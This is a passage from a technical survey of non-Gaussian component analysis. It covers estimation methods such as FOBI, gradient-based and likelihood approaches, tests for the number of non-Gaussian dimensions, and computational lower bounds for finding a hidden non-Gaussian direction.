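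They then repeat the procedure for 4,000 functions f. These are cubes damped by a Gaussian factor, hyperbolic tangents, sines and cosines, each with a range of widths or frequencies. Using many functions helps because any single one can miss a source. The earlier three-point variable (±√3 or 0) has zero excess kurtosis, so the plain cube gives β(h) = 0. With w along the same source, f(z) = sin 2z gives an entry of −0.88.

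The vectors need a common scale before we can combine them, because multiplying h by 100 makes β(h) 100 times longer without adding information. The algorithm therefore divides each estimated vector by an estimate of its standard error. A vector that is only sampling error then has a length of about 1 before any search over w, and longer vectors are more reliable. The algorithm discards vectors shorter than a threshold, which the user calibrates on simulated Gaussian data (Blanchard and colleagues used 1.5). A principal component analysis of the remaining vectors gives n directions that span the estimate of J. We then use this estimate to obtain the index space and the non-Gaussian subspace in the original coordinates, as before.

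Blanchard and colleagues prove that when the covariance matrix is known exactly, the distance of each estimated vector from J shrinks at the rate 1/√N, the usual rate for estimating an average. When the covariance matrix is estimated, their bound is of order √(log N/N). Both bounds hold for all functions in a finite family at once. The second requires E[exp(λ|X|²)] to be finite for some positive λ, which excludes even a Laplace source. The bounds cover only each vector's distance from J, and whether the vectors together span J depends on the functions.

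The simulations used 1,000 observations of ten coordinates, two of them non-Gaussian. They compared the combined algorithm with projection pursuit, which searches for directions that maximise one fixed measure of non-Gaussianity. Projection pursuit was run using FastICA from ten starting points, with either a cubic function or a hyperbolic tangent. Across 100 runs per data set, the tangent worked well when both signals had heavy tails, and the cube when both had light tails. The combined algorithm roughly matched the better choice in both cases. When one signal had heavy tails and the other light ones, its error was clearly lower than with either version of projection pursuit. Projection pursuit also got stuck at local maxima in a small percentage of runs, and up to 500 restarts hardly reduced that percentage.

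All three methods failed when Blanchard and colleagues added enough Gaussian dimensions. As the total number of dimensions rose from 10 towards 50, the error jumped and made the estimate useless, though in three of the four data sets this happened at a higher dimension for the combined algorithm. The methods also failed when the Gaussian coordinates had very different variances. The combined algorithm had little advantage there, probably because all three methods rely on the same estimated whitening.

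*A new algorithm of non-Gaussian component analysis with radial kernel functions* (Kawanabe, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2006) replaced the fixed list of functions with functions learned from the data. Its algorithm, IMAK, builds h from bell-shaped bumps centred on the observations and chooses the bumps' weights to make the normalised vector as long as possible. It then stretches the bumps according to the directions found so far and repeats the fit. In the paper's examples, IMAK tended to do better than the original algorithm, but the repeated fitting makes it slow.

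### The fourth-moment matrix

A much cheaper method uses a single matrix,

R = E[|x|² x xᵀ],

which is a covariance matrix in which each observation counts in proportion to its squared distance from the origin. Jean-François Cardoso introduced the method in 1989 under the name FOBI, for fourth-order blind identification. One whitens the data, averages |x|² x xᵀ over the sample and computes the eigenvectors. There is no starting point and no iterative search for a maximum.

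Stein's identity explains why this works. For h(x) = |x|²x_k, the vector β(h) is the kth column of R − (p + 2)I, where I is the identity matrix. All columns of R − (p + 2)I therefore lie in J, and every direction in the Gaussian part is an eigenvector of R with eigenvalue p + 2. The eigenvectors with other eigenvalues lie in J.

If the sources are independent, we can compute their eigenvalues directly. In coordinates aligned with the sources, the off-diagonal entries of R are zero, and the diagonal entry for source j is

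E[x_j⁴] + Σ_{k≠j} E[x_j²]E[x_k²] = E[x_j⁴] + p − 1.

The eigenvalue is therefore p + 2 plus the excess kurtosis of the source. In three dimensions, a Laplace source has eigenvalue 8 and a Gaussian source has 5. The three-point variable has zero excess kurtosis, so its eigenvalue is also 5, and FOBI cannot distinguish it from the Gaussian sources however many observations there are.

If two non-Gaussian sources have the same excess kurtosis, their FOBI eigenvalues are equal, so FOBI finds the plane they span but not their separate directions. *Fourth Moments and Independent Component Analysis* (2014) shows the same for groups of any size. NGCA doesn't need the separate directions, because it only estimates the non-Gaussian subspace.

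Dependence between signals can help or hinder FOBI. In the earlier mixture of Z, εZ and one more Gaussian source, the first two signals always have the same magnitude, so |x|² contains 2Z² and both signals have eigenvalue 7 instead of 5. FOBI therefore finds their plane even though each signal alone is Gaussian.

The opposite happens with signals that are never active together. Let S₁ be 2 or −2 with probability 1/8 each and otherwise zero, and let S₂ be √13 or −√13 with probability 1/26 each, but only when S₁ is zero. Both have unit variance, and S₁ has fourth moment 4. Because S₁²S₂² is always zero, the diagonal entry for S₁ is

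4 + 0 + (p − 2) = p + 2,

the same as for a Gaussian. Nordhausen, Oja and colleagues (2017), in *Asymptotic and bootstrap tests for the dimension of the non-Gaussian subspace*, who use the eigenvalues of R to test how many signals there are, assume that no unit-variance projection of the signal has fourth moment 3. This assumption is enough for independent signals, but not for dependent ones. Every projection of S₁ and S₂ has positive excess kurtosis, so the pair satisfies the assumption, and yet FOBI misses S₁.

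Other statistics can fill some of these gaps. Virta, Nordhausen and Oja (2016), in *Projection Pursuit for non-Gaussian Independent Components*, maximise a weighted sum of the squared third and fourth cumulants, which also detects skewed sources with zero excess kurtosis. It still misses the three-point variable, whose distribution is symmetric. *Polynomial Time and Sample Complexity for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2017) presents an algorithm called Reweighted PCA, which uses two matrices. One of them weights each observation by exp(−α|x|²), so points far from the origin count less. For independent sources with α = 1/2, the weighted variance of each source can be computed with a short integral or sum.

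| Source with unit variance | Excess kurtosis | Eigenvalue of R for p = 3 | Weighted variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Laplace | 3 | 8 | 0.36 |
| Uniform | −1.2 | 3.8 | 0.66 |
| Random sign | −2 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Three-point variable | 0 | 5 | 0.30 |

The three-point variable now differs clearly from the Gaussian. Under the conditions of the accompanying theorem, at least one of the two matrices yields directions close to J, using a number of samples that grows polynomially with the dimension. A single run may find only part of J.

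Estimates of fourth moments are noisy. With one Laplace and two Gaussian sources and 1,000 observations, the formula of Nordhausen and colleagues gives a standard error of about 0.2 for a Gaussian diagonal entry of R, which is small compared with the gap between 5 and 8. The noise matters more in higher dimensions. In *The kurtosis of normal variance-mean mixtures*, Javed (2026) simulated heavy-tailed data in ten dimensions and estimated the full array of fourth cumulants. The error was about 1.5 to 1.7 times the size of the true array with 1,000 observations, and still about half its size with 10,000. Maximising the sample kurtosis gave a direction whose absolute cosine with the correct one averaged 0.40 to 0.51 with 1,000 observations and 0.63 to 0.76 with 10,000. Two unrelated directions in ten dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.26. Javed's distributions have no separate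 Gaussian part, so these figures measure the noise in fourth-order statistics, not the accuracy of any NGCA method.

### The gradient of the log-density

The method of Sasaki and colleagues needs no choice of function h. In whitened coordinates the earlier density formula becomes p(x) = g(Bᵀx)φ(x), where the columns of B span J and φ is the standard Gaussian density in p dimensions. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

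∇log p(x) + x = B ∇log g(Bᵀx).

The right-hand side is a combination of the columns of B, so the left-hand side, which we write as v(x), lies in J at every point x. Integration by parts shows that β(h) = E[h(x)v(x)], so the vectors in the original algorithm are weighted averages of v(x). Such an average can cancel to zero even where v(x) is large. Sasaki and colleagues avoid the cancellation by computing the matrix E[v(x)v(x)ᵀ] and taking its n leading eigenvectors.

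If the first coordinate is a Laplace source and the rest are Gaussian, the first entry of v(x) is x₁ − √2 sign(x₁) and the others are zero. The matrix then has eigenvalue 1 along the Laplace source and 0 in every Gaussian direction.

The difficulty is that v(x) involves the unknown density. Estimating a density in many dimensions and then differentiating it gives poor results, so Sasaki and colleagues fit the gradient directly. Let g_j be a candidate for the jth partial derivative of log p. Its expected squared error, after integration by parts, equals

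E[g_j(x)² + 2 ∂g_j(x)/∂x_j]

plus a constant that does not depend on g_j. We can estimate this expression from the sample without knowing p. The candidates are weighted sums of up to 100 fixed functions, each the derivative of a Gaussian bump centred on a randomly chosen observation. The best weights, with a penalty on large values, solve a system of linear equations. Cross-validation sets the widths of the bumps and the strength of the penalty.

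Sasaki and colleagues prove that their estimate converges at a rate of 1/√N to the subspace that the same type of fit would give with unlimited data. They describe this as the true subspace, but it need not be exactly J, because the penalty does not shrink to zero and the number of bumps stays limited. The method also requires the data to have a density, which the mixture of Z, εZ and a third source does not have.

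In simulations with two signals and eight Gaussian coordinates, the gradient method had a lower average error over 50 runs than the original algorithm and IMAK when the signals were Gaussian mixtures or heavy-tailed, even with fairly few observations. For light-tailed signals it did badly until the sample was large enough, presumably because the gradient of their log-density is harder to estimate. It was slower than the original algorithm but faster than IMAK.

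Sasaki and colleagues also reduced seven standard datasets to a few dimensions and trained a classifier on the reduced data. The table shows the average percentage of misclassified test cases for four of the datasets, with six dimensions kept.

| Dataset (original dimensions) | Sasaki and colleagues | Blanchard and colleagues | IMAK | Principal component analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| australian (14) | 15.4 | 15.2 | 30.7 | 14.2 |
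| SUSY (18) | 23.3 | 24.8 | 31.7 | 25.5 |
| shuttle (9) | 3.0 | 10.2 | 16.8 | 8.5 |
| vehicle (18) | 30.7 | 26.6 | 50.3 | 34.3 |

No method is best on every dataset, and on the australian data ordinary principal component analysis has the lowest error of the four. Classification is also an indirect test, because the true non-Gaussian subspace of these datasets is unknown and the class labels may depend on directions outside it.

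Like the original algorithm, the gradient method becomes unreliable when the covariance matrix is close to singular, because whitening then magnifies small errors. Shiino, Sasaki and colleagues (2016) developed a variant without whitening and reported better results in experiments in *Whitening-Free Least-Squares Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*.

### Likelihood with a Gaussian remainder

If the non-Gaussian signals are independent, we can estimate their individual columns and the subspace together. Risk, Matteson and Ruppert (2015), in *Linear Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Maximum Likelihood*, do this for a model with n independent non-Gaussian sources and p − n Gaussian ones. Let w₁, …, w_p be perpendicular read-out directions of length one in whitened coordinates. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood of one observation is

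log f₁(w₁·x) + ⋯ + log f_n(w_n·x) + log φ(w_{n+1}·x) + ⋯ + log φ(w_p·x),

where f_j is the density of source j and φ is now the standard Gaussian density of a single variable.

Every read-out of the whitened sample has variance one, so its average Gaussian log-likelihood is −½(log 2π + 1) = −1.419 in any direction. Rotating the Gaussian sources therefore leaves the likelihood unchanged, even in a finite sample, and the algorithm only has to find the n directions that maximise the non-Gaussian terms. For a Laplace source with the correct density, the average log-likelihood is −1.347, which is 0.072 per observation higher than for a Gaussian read-out, or about 72 higher over 1,000 observations.

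The densities f_j are usually unknown. One version of the method uses a logistic density for every source. A more flexible version multiplies the Gaussian density by exp(g), where g is a smooth curve fitted to the data. It alternates between updating the curves and the directions. Both versions can stop at a local maximum, so Risk and colleagues started each simulation from 20 initial matrices and kept the best result.

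The estimated directions provably converge to the true ones, up to order and sign, if the method uses the true densities. If it uses the wrong densities, the true directions are still a local maximum when the assumed and true densities satisfy a certain inequality, but the global maximum may lie elsewhere. Under further conditions, the local estimates converge at the rate 1/√N. The logistic density fails the inequality for a light-tailed mixture of two Gaussians, and the logistic version of the method did not recover such sources in the simulations.

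The main comparison was with the common practice of reducing the data by principal component analysis before running ICA. Risk and colleagues simulated two non-Gaussian sources and three Gaussian ones in five coordinates, with 1,000 observations and 112 repetitions per setting. When the non-Gaussian sources contributed five times as much variance as the Gaussian ones, most methods recovered most kinds of source. When the ratio was reversed, every method that began with principal component analysis failed, because that step keeps the directions of largest variance and so discarded the signal. The flexible likelihood method generally did best, but no method performed well when noise affected all five dimensions and was five times as strong as the signal.

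Risk and colleagues also applied the flexible version to brain scans of eleven people and estimated 30 components per person. The scan they describe in detail had about 230,000 locations and 272 time points. A median of eight components per person had no close match among those from principal component analysis followed by ICA. One of these unmatched components was active along the edge of the brain, which is typical of head movement. The true sources are unknown, so the evidence that these components are real is their plausible shapes.

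### What ordinary ICA returns among Gaussian sources

ICA run with as many sources as coordinates returns a full set of columns whether or not the sources are Gaussian. The columns for non-Gaussian sources can be accurate. The remaining columns approximately span the Gaussian subspace, but their individual directions do not estimate anything.

When all the weight of w lies on Gaussian sources, the exact vector β(h) for h(x) = f(w·x) is zero. Its estimate from a sample is a short random vector. FastICA rescales this estimate to length one, so it looks like any other result. The algorithm of Blanchard and colleagues keeps the length and can therefore discard the vector as noise.

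In a mixture with two Gaussian sources and 1,000 observations, the sample excess kurtosis of one Gaussian read-out has a standard error of about 0.15. As we rotate the read-out within the plane of the two sources, its sample kurtosis rises and falls slightly. FastICA with a cubic function converges to a local maximum of its absolute value, and the position of that maximum is random. Rotating the two Gaussian sources doesn't change the distribution of the sample, so an algorithm that treats all directions alike is equally likely to return any angle.

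In the earlier three-dimensional example, each estimated Gaussian column could therefore be near any point on the ellipse that the rotated columns trace. More data would bring these estimates closer to the ellipse but would not determine the angle. The estimated column of the Laplace source would converge to the true column, up to scale.

With more Gaussian dimensions, the sample kurtosis can have many local maxima, and the starting point determines which one the algorithm reaches. *A study of the fixed points and spurious solutions* (2014) notes that when FastICA extracts one source at a time, its result depends largely on the initial vector. The paper also found that FastICA can converge to a direction that does not recover any source when non-Gaussian sources have certain asymmetric two-peaked distributions.

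Columns that repeat across runs on one dataset may still be meaningless. FOBI uses no starting point, so it returns identical columns every time. In three dimensions, two Gaussian sources both have an exact eigenvalue of 5, but in a sample the eigenvalues might be 5.1 and 4.9, and this chance difference determines two specific eigenvectors. A new sample from the same distribution would give different ones. To detect the problem, we can split the data in half, analyse each half separately and compare the columns. Those for the Gaussian sources will generally differ between the halves.

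The search also makes noise look less Gaussian than it is, because the algorithm picks the most extreme of many directions. *Group Linear non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Applications to Neuroimaging* (2021) measures this effect by running ICA on simulated Gaussian data and recording the largest non-Gaussianity that arises by chance. A component from real data counts as evidence of a signal only if its non-Gaussianity exceeds that level.

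Directions that look non-Gaussian only by chance can displace real sources. Risk and colleagues simulated three image-like sources mixed with 47 Gaussian noise images, each with 1,089 pixels. When they extracted three components one at a time with FastICA, the third was typically spurious, and one real source was missing. Neighbouring pixels of the noise images were correlated, which left fewer independent observations than pixels and made accidental departures from a Gaussian shape larger. Both likelihood methods recovered all three sources in every simulation of this kind. But when the noise affected all 50 dimensions, the flexible version also typically missed one source. In the run that Risk and colleagues examined, the spurious component had a higher likelihood than the true one.

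FastICA can also miss a single non-Gaussian direction among many Gaussian ones. In the experiments in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025), it did not recover such a direction from d² samples in d dimensions, but with d⁴ samples it recovered the direction within a few steps.

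## Estimating how many dimensions are non-Gaussian

Most of the methods above need the dimension n of the non-Gaussian subspace as an input, and researchers rarely know it. Setting n too low loses signal. For example, if whitened data contain a Laplace source, a uniform source and a Gaussian one, the fourth-moment matrix R has eigenvalues 8, 3.8 and 5, where 5 is the Gaussian value p + 2. With n = 1, FOBI keeps the Laplace source, whose eigenvalue is furthest from 5, and discards the uniform source as noise, so the uniform source can't be recovered from the retained direction.

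Setting n, the number of non-Gaussian dimensions, too high makes the subspace non-unique, by the theorem of Theis and colleagues. The estimate then includes Gaussian directions that vary from sample to sample. This mistake is easier to repair than setting n too low, because ICA within the estimated subspace can still find independent signals. However, the user may mistake an extra direction for a signal.

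### Testing the eigenvalues

Nordhausen and colleagues test the hypothesis that exactly p − k eigenvalues of R equal p + 2, which they read as a signal of dimension k. We compute R from N observations and take the m = p − k eigenvalues d₁, …, d_m that lie closest to p + 2. The test statistic, suitably scaled, is

T_k = N[(d₁ − p − 2)² + ⋯ + (d_m − p − 2)²].

If the true dimension is k, then in large samples T_k is distributed approximately as

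2σ χ²_a + (2σ + 4m) χ²₁,

with a = (m − 1)(m + 2)/2 and σ = Var(|x|²) + 8. Here χ²_a is the sum of a squared independent standard Gaussians, and the two terms are independent. The term with χ²_a comes from differences among the m eigenvalues, and the other from the distance between their average and p + 2.

The number σ depends on the signal as well as the noise. R weights each observation by |x|², so a heavy-tailed signal also makes the estimated Gaussian eigenvalues less accurate. We can estimate σ without knowing the number of non-Gaussian dimensions by averaging |x|⁴ over the sample and adding 8 − p².

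With one Laplace and two Gaussian sources, σ is 17. For k = 1 the limit is 34χ²₂ + 42χ²₁, and its 5 per cent critical value is about 287. Suppose 1,000 observations give the eigenvalues 8.1, 5.2 and 4.8. Then T₁ = 1,000 × (0.04 + 0.04) = 80, which is below 287, so we do not reject k = 1. For k = 0 the sum also includes the Laplace eigenvalue, which raises T₀ to 9,690. The critical value is below 500, so we reject k = 0.

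If k is smaller than the true dimension, T_k grows in proportion to N, so the test eventually rejects. If k is larger, the test uses only the closest of the Gaussian eigenvalues, so T_k is smaller than usual and the test rejects less often than its nominal level. These results assume that no unit-variance projection of the signal has fourth moment 3. As we saw, that assumption is not quite enough for dependent signals.

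### The bootstrap version

The limiting distribution is the same as if we knew the Gaussian subspace in advance. In a small sample, however, estimating that subspace adds variation that the limiting distribution doesn't include, so Nordhausen and colleagues also approximate the distribution by simulating data for which the hypothesis is true.

1. Estimate the k signal directions and the p − k Gaussian ones.
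2. Draw N observations from the data with replacement.
3. Keep the signal part of each drawn observation and replace its other p − k whitened coordinates with new standard Gaussian numbers.
4. Recompute T_k, and repeat the procedure M times.

The p-value is (b + 1)/(M + 1), where b of the M simulated statistics are at least as large as the observed one. Drawing whole observations preserves any dependence between the signals. If we assume the signals are independent, we can resample each one separately.

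Nordhausen and colleagues tried both versions on three kinds of simulated data, with 1,000 repetitions each. One was a mixture of three Gaussian clusters. Another had two pairs of signals whose scatter plots formed the Greek letters μ and Ω. The last had independent exponential, chi-squared and uniform sources. The table shows the percentage of repetitions in which the bootstrap test rejected the null hypothesis at the 5 per cent level.

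| Data | Dimension tested | N = 500 | N = 1,000 | N = 2,000 | N = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters, p = 6 | 1 (false) | 12.8 | 25.2 | 46.6 | 95.0 |
| | 2 (true) | 3.1 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 5.9 |
| Greek letters, p = 7 | 3 (false) | 32.8 | 96.4 | 100 | 100 |
| | 4 (true) | 6.5 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| Independent sources, p = 6 | 2 (false) | 79.6 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 |
| | 3 (true) | 5.1 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.1 |

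The bootstrap test stayed close to the nominal level throughout, but for the clusters it needed about 5,000 observations to detect the second dimension reliably. The version based on the limiting distribution rejected too rarely for the clusters. With 500 observations, it rejected the true dimension in only 0.3 per cent of runs and the false one in 4 per cent. For the Greek letters at the same sample size, however, it rejected the false dimension more often than the bootstrap did, in 57.7 per cent of runs compared with 32.8 per cent.

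The number of non-Gaussian dimensions is much harder to estimate when there are more Gaussian ones. *Asymptotic and bootstrap tests for subspace dimension* (Nordhausen, Oja and Tyler, 2016) reports simulations that mix two exponential sources and a uniform one with either 3 or 12 Gaussian sources. With 1,000 observations and 3 Gaussian sources, the bootstrap test that assumes independent sources rejected the false hypothesis of two non-Gaussian dimensions in 99.6 per cent of runs. With 12 Gaussian sources, it rejected that hypothesis in only 21 per cent of runs and the true hypothesis of three in 12 per cent, so its result carried little information. With 12 Gaussian sources and 5,000 observations, it again rejected the false hypothesis in almost every run.

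With 15 coordinates, the uniform source is the one that is hard to distinguish from the Gaussian sources. Its eigenvalue is 15.8, and the Gaussian value is 17. A rough calculation from the limit theory suggests that, with 1,000 observations, sampling error spreads the 12 Gaussian eigenvalues between about 15.7 and 18.3, a range that includes 15.8. With six coordinates, the three Gaussian eigenvalues should lie between about 7.6 and 8.4, above the uniform source's 6.8.

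### From tests to an estimate

To estimate the dimension, we can test k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and take the first k that the test does not reject. In the Laplace example this gives 1. At a fixed 5 per cent level the estimate does not converge to the true dimension, because the test rejects the true k in about 5 per cent of samples, however large, and the estimate is then too high. For the estimate to converge, the critical value must grow with N, but more slowly than N, so that T_k still exceeds it when k is too small.

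Nordhausen and colleagues suggest lowering the significance level in proportion to 1/N, for instance from 5 per cent at 1,000 observations to 0.5 per cent at 10,000. A bootstrap with M = 200 simulated samples cannot produce a p-value below 1/201, just under 0.5 per cent, so stricter levels need more samples.

We can also start with a large k and work down until the first rejection, or halve the range of candidates at each step, which saves time when p is large. All these searches can be made consistent, but they may disagree on a particular sample. The upward search stops as soon as one test lacks the power to reject, and it then misses any remaining non-Gaussian dimensions. The downward search can falsely reject at any k above the true dimension, although this happens less often than the nominal level suggests.

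### Replacing the fourth-moment matrix

FOBI uses two scatter matrices, the covariance matrix and the fourth-moment matrix. A scatter matrix changes in the same way as a covariance matrix when we transform the data linearly. Radojicic and Nordhausen showed that other pairs of scatter matrices can also separate the Gaussian part. We standardise the data with one matrix and compute the eigenvalues of the other. The Gaussian directions still share one eigenvalue, but it now depends on the chosen matrices and on the unknown signals, so we can't compare the eigenvalues with p + 2.

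The test statistic therefore uses the p − k eigenvalues that lie closest together. It equals N times the sum of their squared distances from their average. The number of Gaussian dimensions must be at least two and must exceed the number of signals that share any one eigenvalue. There is no general formula for the limiting distribution, so the test relies on the bootstrap.

Radojicic and Nordhausen compared FOBI with a pair of matrices that give less weight to distant observations, one based on the Cauchy distribution and the other on Peter Huber's weighting scheme. They simulated three signals and three Gaussian sources, with 1,000 repetitions and M = 200. In one design, two dependent signals traced the letter Γ and the third was chi-squared. In the other, the signals were independent, each with a distribution that was a mixture of two Gaussians, and one had zero excess kurtosis. The table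 gives rejection rates (%) at the 5% level from a bootstrap that allows dependent signals.

| Data | Dimension tested | Matrices | N = 500 | N = 1,000 | N = 2,000 | N = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter Γ | 2 (false) | FOBI | 36.3 | 55.3 | 83.9 | 98.6 |
| | | Cauchy–Huber | 95.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | 3 (true) | FOBI | 3.5 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| | | Cauchy–Huber | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
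| Mixtures | 2 (false) | FOBI | 7.6 | 7.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| | | Cauchy–Huber | 93.8 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |
| | 3 (true) | FOBI | 1.4 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| | | Cauchy–Huber | 10.7 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 5.2 |

For the mixtures, FOBI rejects dimension 2 about as often as it would reject a true hypothesis, and more data do not help. The source with zero excess kurtosis has the same eigenvalue as a Gaussian source, like the earlier three-point variable, so the hypothesis is true of the eigenvalues. The missed source is far from Gaussian, with one peak at −5 and a higher one at 5, each with standard deviation 1.

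The Cauchy–Huber pair was also less affected by outliers. When Radojicic and Nordhausen shifted 0.5 per cent of the observations by 10 in every coordinate, FOBI's rejection rate for the false dimension in the Γ data fell from 55 to 18 per cent at 1,000 observations, while the Cauchy–Huber pair's rate stayed at 100 per cent. In the mixtures, outliers raised FOBI's rate from 6 to 93 per cent at 4,000 observations. This increase probably occurred because the outliers added a non-Gaussian direction of their own, and FOBI still could not detect the two-peaked source.

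The choice between the two ways of resampling the signals can matter more than Radojicic and Nordhausen suggest when they describe it as only of minor relevance. At 500 observations, the Cauchy–Huber test rejected the true dimension of the mixtures in 37 per cent of runs when they resampled each signal separately, and in 11 per cent when they kept the signals together. The signals in this design are independent, so a false assumption of independence cannot explain the difference. Keeping the signals together seems the safer choice for the Cauchy–Huber pair.

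### Thresholds from simulated Gaussian data

Theis and colleagues estimate the dimension by simulation rather than from a limiting distribution. The original NGCA algorithm ends with a principal component analysis of its vectors β(h), and the eigenvalues are larger in the non-Gaussian subspace than in the Gaussian one. To find out how large an eigenvalue can be by chance, Theis and colleagues run the algorithm many times on purely Gaussian data with the same number of coordinates and record the largest eigenvalue each time. The estimated dimension is the number of eigenvalues in the real data that exceed the 95th percentile of these recorded values.

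They tested the rule on seven kinds of synthetic mixture, with 100 runs of each. It was correct in 99 per cent of runs and off by one dimension in the rest. The mixtures came from earlier work on NGCA and matched its model, so the result shows that the rule works when the algorithm does. The threshold comes from data without any signal, but a heavy-tailed signal can increase the sampling error in the Gaussian directions, as the formula for σ shows for FOBI.

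Later procedures adjust the comparison to the number of non-Gaussian components being tested. *Optimization and Testing in Linear Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2017) orders the estimated components from most to least non-Gaussian. To test whether there are only k − 1 signals, it keeps the first k − 1 components, replaces the rest with simulated Gaussian ones and repeats the simulation many times. This takes less computation than a full bootstrap because it does not resample the data. *Group Linear non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Applications to Neuroimaging* simulates only the p − k supposedly Gaussian components and runs FOBI on them.

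A fixed formula can replace the simulation when components are extracted one at a time. An algorithm in *Efficient Estimation of Unique Components in Independent Component Analysis by Matrix Representation* (2024) runs FastICA from several starting points and keeps the best result. It stops when a measure computed from that result's excess kurtosis falls below 2(r + 1)r/N, where r is the number of dimensions still to be searched and N is the number of observations. With 1,000 observations, the threshold is 0.22 for r = 10 and 0.004 for r = 1. It has to be higher for larger r because the search covers more directions.

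### Estimators from economics and high-dimensional statistics

Economists have estimated the number of non-Gaussian sources from the rank of a matrix. *Robust Estimation of the non-Gaussian Dimension in Structural Linear Models* (Cabello, 2022) describes a method by Guay that arranges the fourth cumulants of the prediction errors in a matrix. The rank of this matrix gives the number of shocks with non-zero excess kurtosis, and we can estimate the rank without first estimating the mixing matrix. Guay's method assumes that each prediction error mixes only shocks from the same moment. Cabello allows mixtures of shocks from different times and also uses third cumulants to detect skewness. In a well-known dataset on fiscal policy, Guay's method found one non-Gaussian shock, and Cabello's found at least two.

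Estimating the dimension and then analysing the sources uses the same data twice. Junare warns that preliminary tests can distort the confidence intervals computed afterwards, but proves that the bootstrap test for more than one Gaussian shock avoids this problem in large samples. That test does not count the non-Gaussian dimensions, and its guarantee does not extend to the sequential procedures above.

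Recent work has also addressed data in which the number of coordinates is comparable to the number of observations. Radojičić and Virta (2025), in *Dimension estimation in PCA model using high-dimensional data augmentation*, study an estimator that adds artificial noise variables to the data to locate the boundary between signal and noise. They find that the original version is inconsistent in this setting and propose a modified one, but their method is for principal component analysis, where the signal is distinguished by its variance. Liu, Wang and Lopes (2026), in *A Goodness-of-Fit Test for Independent Component Models in High Dimensions*, test whether a model with independent sources fits the data, but do not estimate how many of the sources are Gaussian. Their test avoids whitening, which often limits such tests in high dimensions.

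### What a non-rejection means

If a test does not reject dimension k, the data are compatible with p − k Gaussian dimensions under the chosen statistic, but some of those dimensions may still be non-Gaussian. The test may have too few observations, as with the uniform source among 12 Gaussian ones, in which case a larger sample will reveal the signal. Or the statistic may be unable to detect the signal at any sample size, as with FOBI and the two-peaked source, in which case only another statistic will help. The non-rejection alone does not distinguish between these two cases.

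It is therefore worth testing the supposedly Gaussian part again with a different pair of scatter matrices or with third cumulants. Histograms of its individual coordinates are a weaker check, because FOBI cannot separate the two-peaked source from the three Gaussian ones and returns four arbitrary perpendicular directions in the space they share. Each coordinate may mix the two-peaked source with Gaussian noise, which makes its histogram look more Gaussian than the source is.

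In real data, probably no direction is exactly Gaussian, so a rejection also needs careful interpretation. As the sample grows, the tests detect smaller departures, and the estimated dimension tends to rise even if the distribution stays the same. Comparisons of the estimated dimensions of two datasets should therefore use equal numbers of observations.

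## When non-Gaussian directions cannot be detected in practice

The uniqueness theorems assume that the exact distribution of the data is known, but a researcher has only N observations and limited computing time. The sample may be too small to reveal a direction that the distribution determines. Even when the sample is large enough, finding the direction may require a search that no computer could finish. Theoretical computer scientists study both obstacles in a simple case, where one non-Gaussian direction is hidden in otherwise Gaussian data.

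### One hidden direction

Let A be a distribution on the real line whose first m moments are those of a standard Gaussian, with m at least two. We choose a unit vector v in p dimensions at random. For each observation x, the projection v·x has distribution A, and the coordinates perpendicular to v are independent standard Gaussians. The data are white, so v is both the mixing column and the read-out direction. The task is to find v, or at least to distinguish the data from purely Gaussian data.

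If A is not Gaussian, the essential dimension is one and the distribution determines v up to sign. According to Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues (2024), in *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, a number of observations proportional to p is enough to determine v approximately, under mild conditions on A. The known methods that achieve this lay a fine grid over the unit sphere, project the data onto each grid direction and compare the result with A. The size of the grid, and therefore the computing time, grows exponentially with p. The chance that a wrong direction passes the comparison falls exponentially with N, so N only has to grow in proportion to p. In 100 dimensions, a grid of 2¹⁰⁰ directions would require about 10³⁰ projections.

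Faster methods mostly use low-order statistics, which do not depend on v here. Any polynomial of degree at most m in the coordinates of x can be rewritten in coordinates aligned with v. Each term is then a power of v·x, of order at most m, times powers of independent Gaussian coordinates, so its expectation is the same as for purely Gaussian data. For example, if m is at least four, the fourth-moment matrix R equals (p + 2)I exactly, and FOBI cannot identify v.

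The random sign used earlier matches the first three moments of a standard Gaussian, and the three-point variable (±√3 or 0) matches the first five. In general, a suitable distribution on k points matches the first 2k − 1 moments. With four points, the variable takes the values ±0.742 with probability 0.454 each and ±2.334 with probability 0.046 each, and it matches the first seven. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, build their hard cases from this family. They shrink the k-point variable slightly and add a little Gaussian noise. The noise spreads each point into a narrow peak, and the two changes together leave the matched moments unchanged.

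### Why a wrong direction gives no hint

Suppose we project the data onto a unit vector w that is not v, and let ρ = w·v. The projection has the distribution of

ρT + √(1 − ρ²) Z,

where T follows A and Z is an independent standard Gaussian. If ρ is small, the projection is almost entirely Gaussian noise. We can measure what remains of A with the χ²-divergence, which for a density f and the standard Gaussian density φ is the integral of (f − φ)²/φ. It is zero only if the two densities agree.

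Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart prove that the χ²-divergence of the projection is at most ρ^(2(m+1)) times that of A. They write the density of A as φ times a sum of Hermite polynomials, one of each degree, which are orthogonal under the Gaussian distribution. Matching the first m moments makes the coefficients of degrees 1 to m zero. Projecting onto w multiplies the coefficient of degree i by ρⁱ, so each remaining coefficient is multiplied by at most ρ^(m+1). The divergence is the sum of the squares of these coefficients, so it is multiplied by at most ρ^(2(m+1)).

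In 100 dimensions, a random w typically has a ρ of about 0.1. With m = 5, the divergence shrinks by a factor of 10¹², and no realistic sample would show a difference from a Gaussian. A search that starts at a random direction and follows small improvements finds almost no detectable improvement until it is close to v.

### The statistical-query bound

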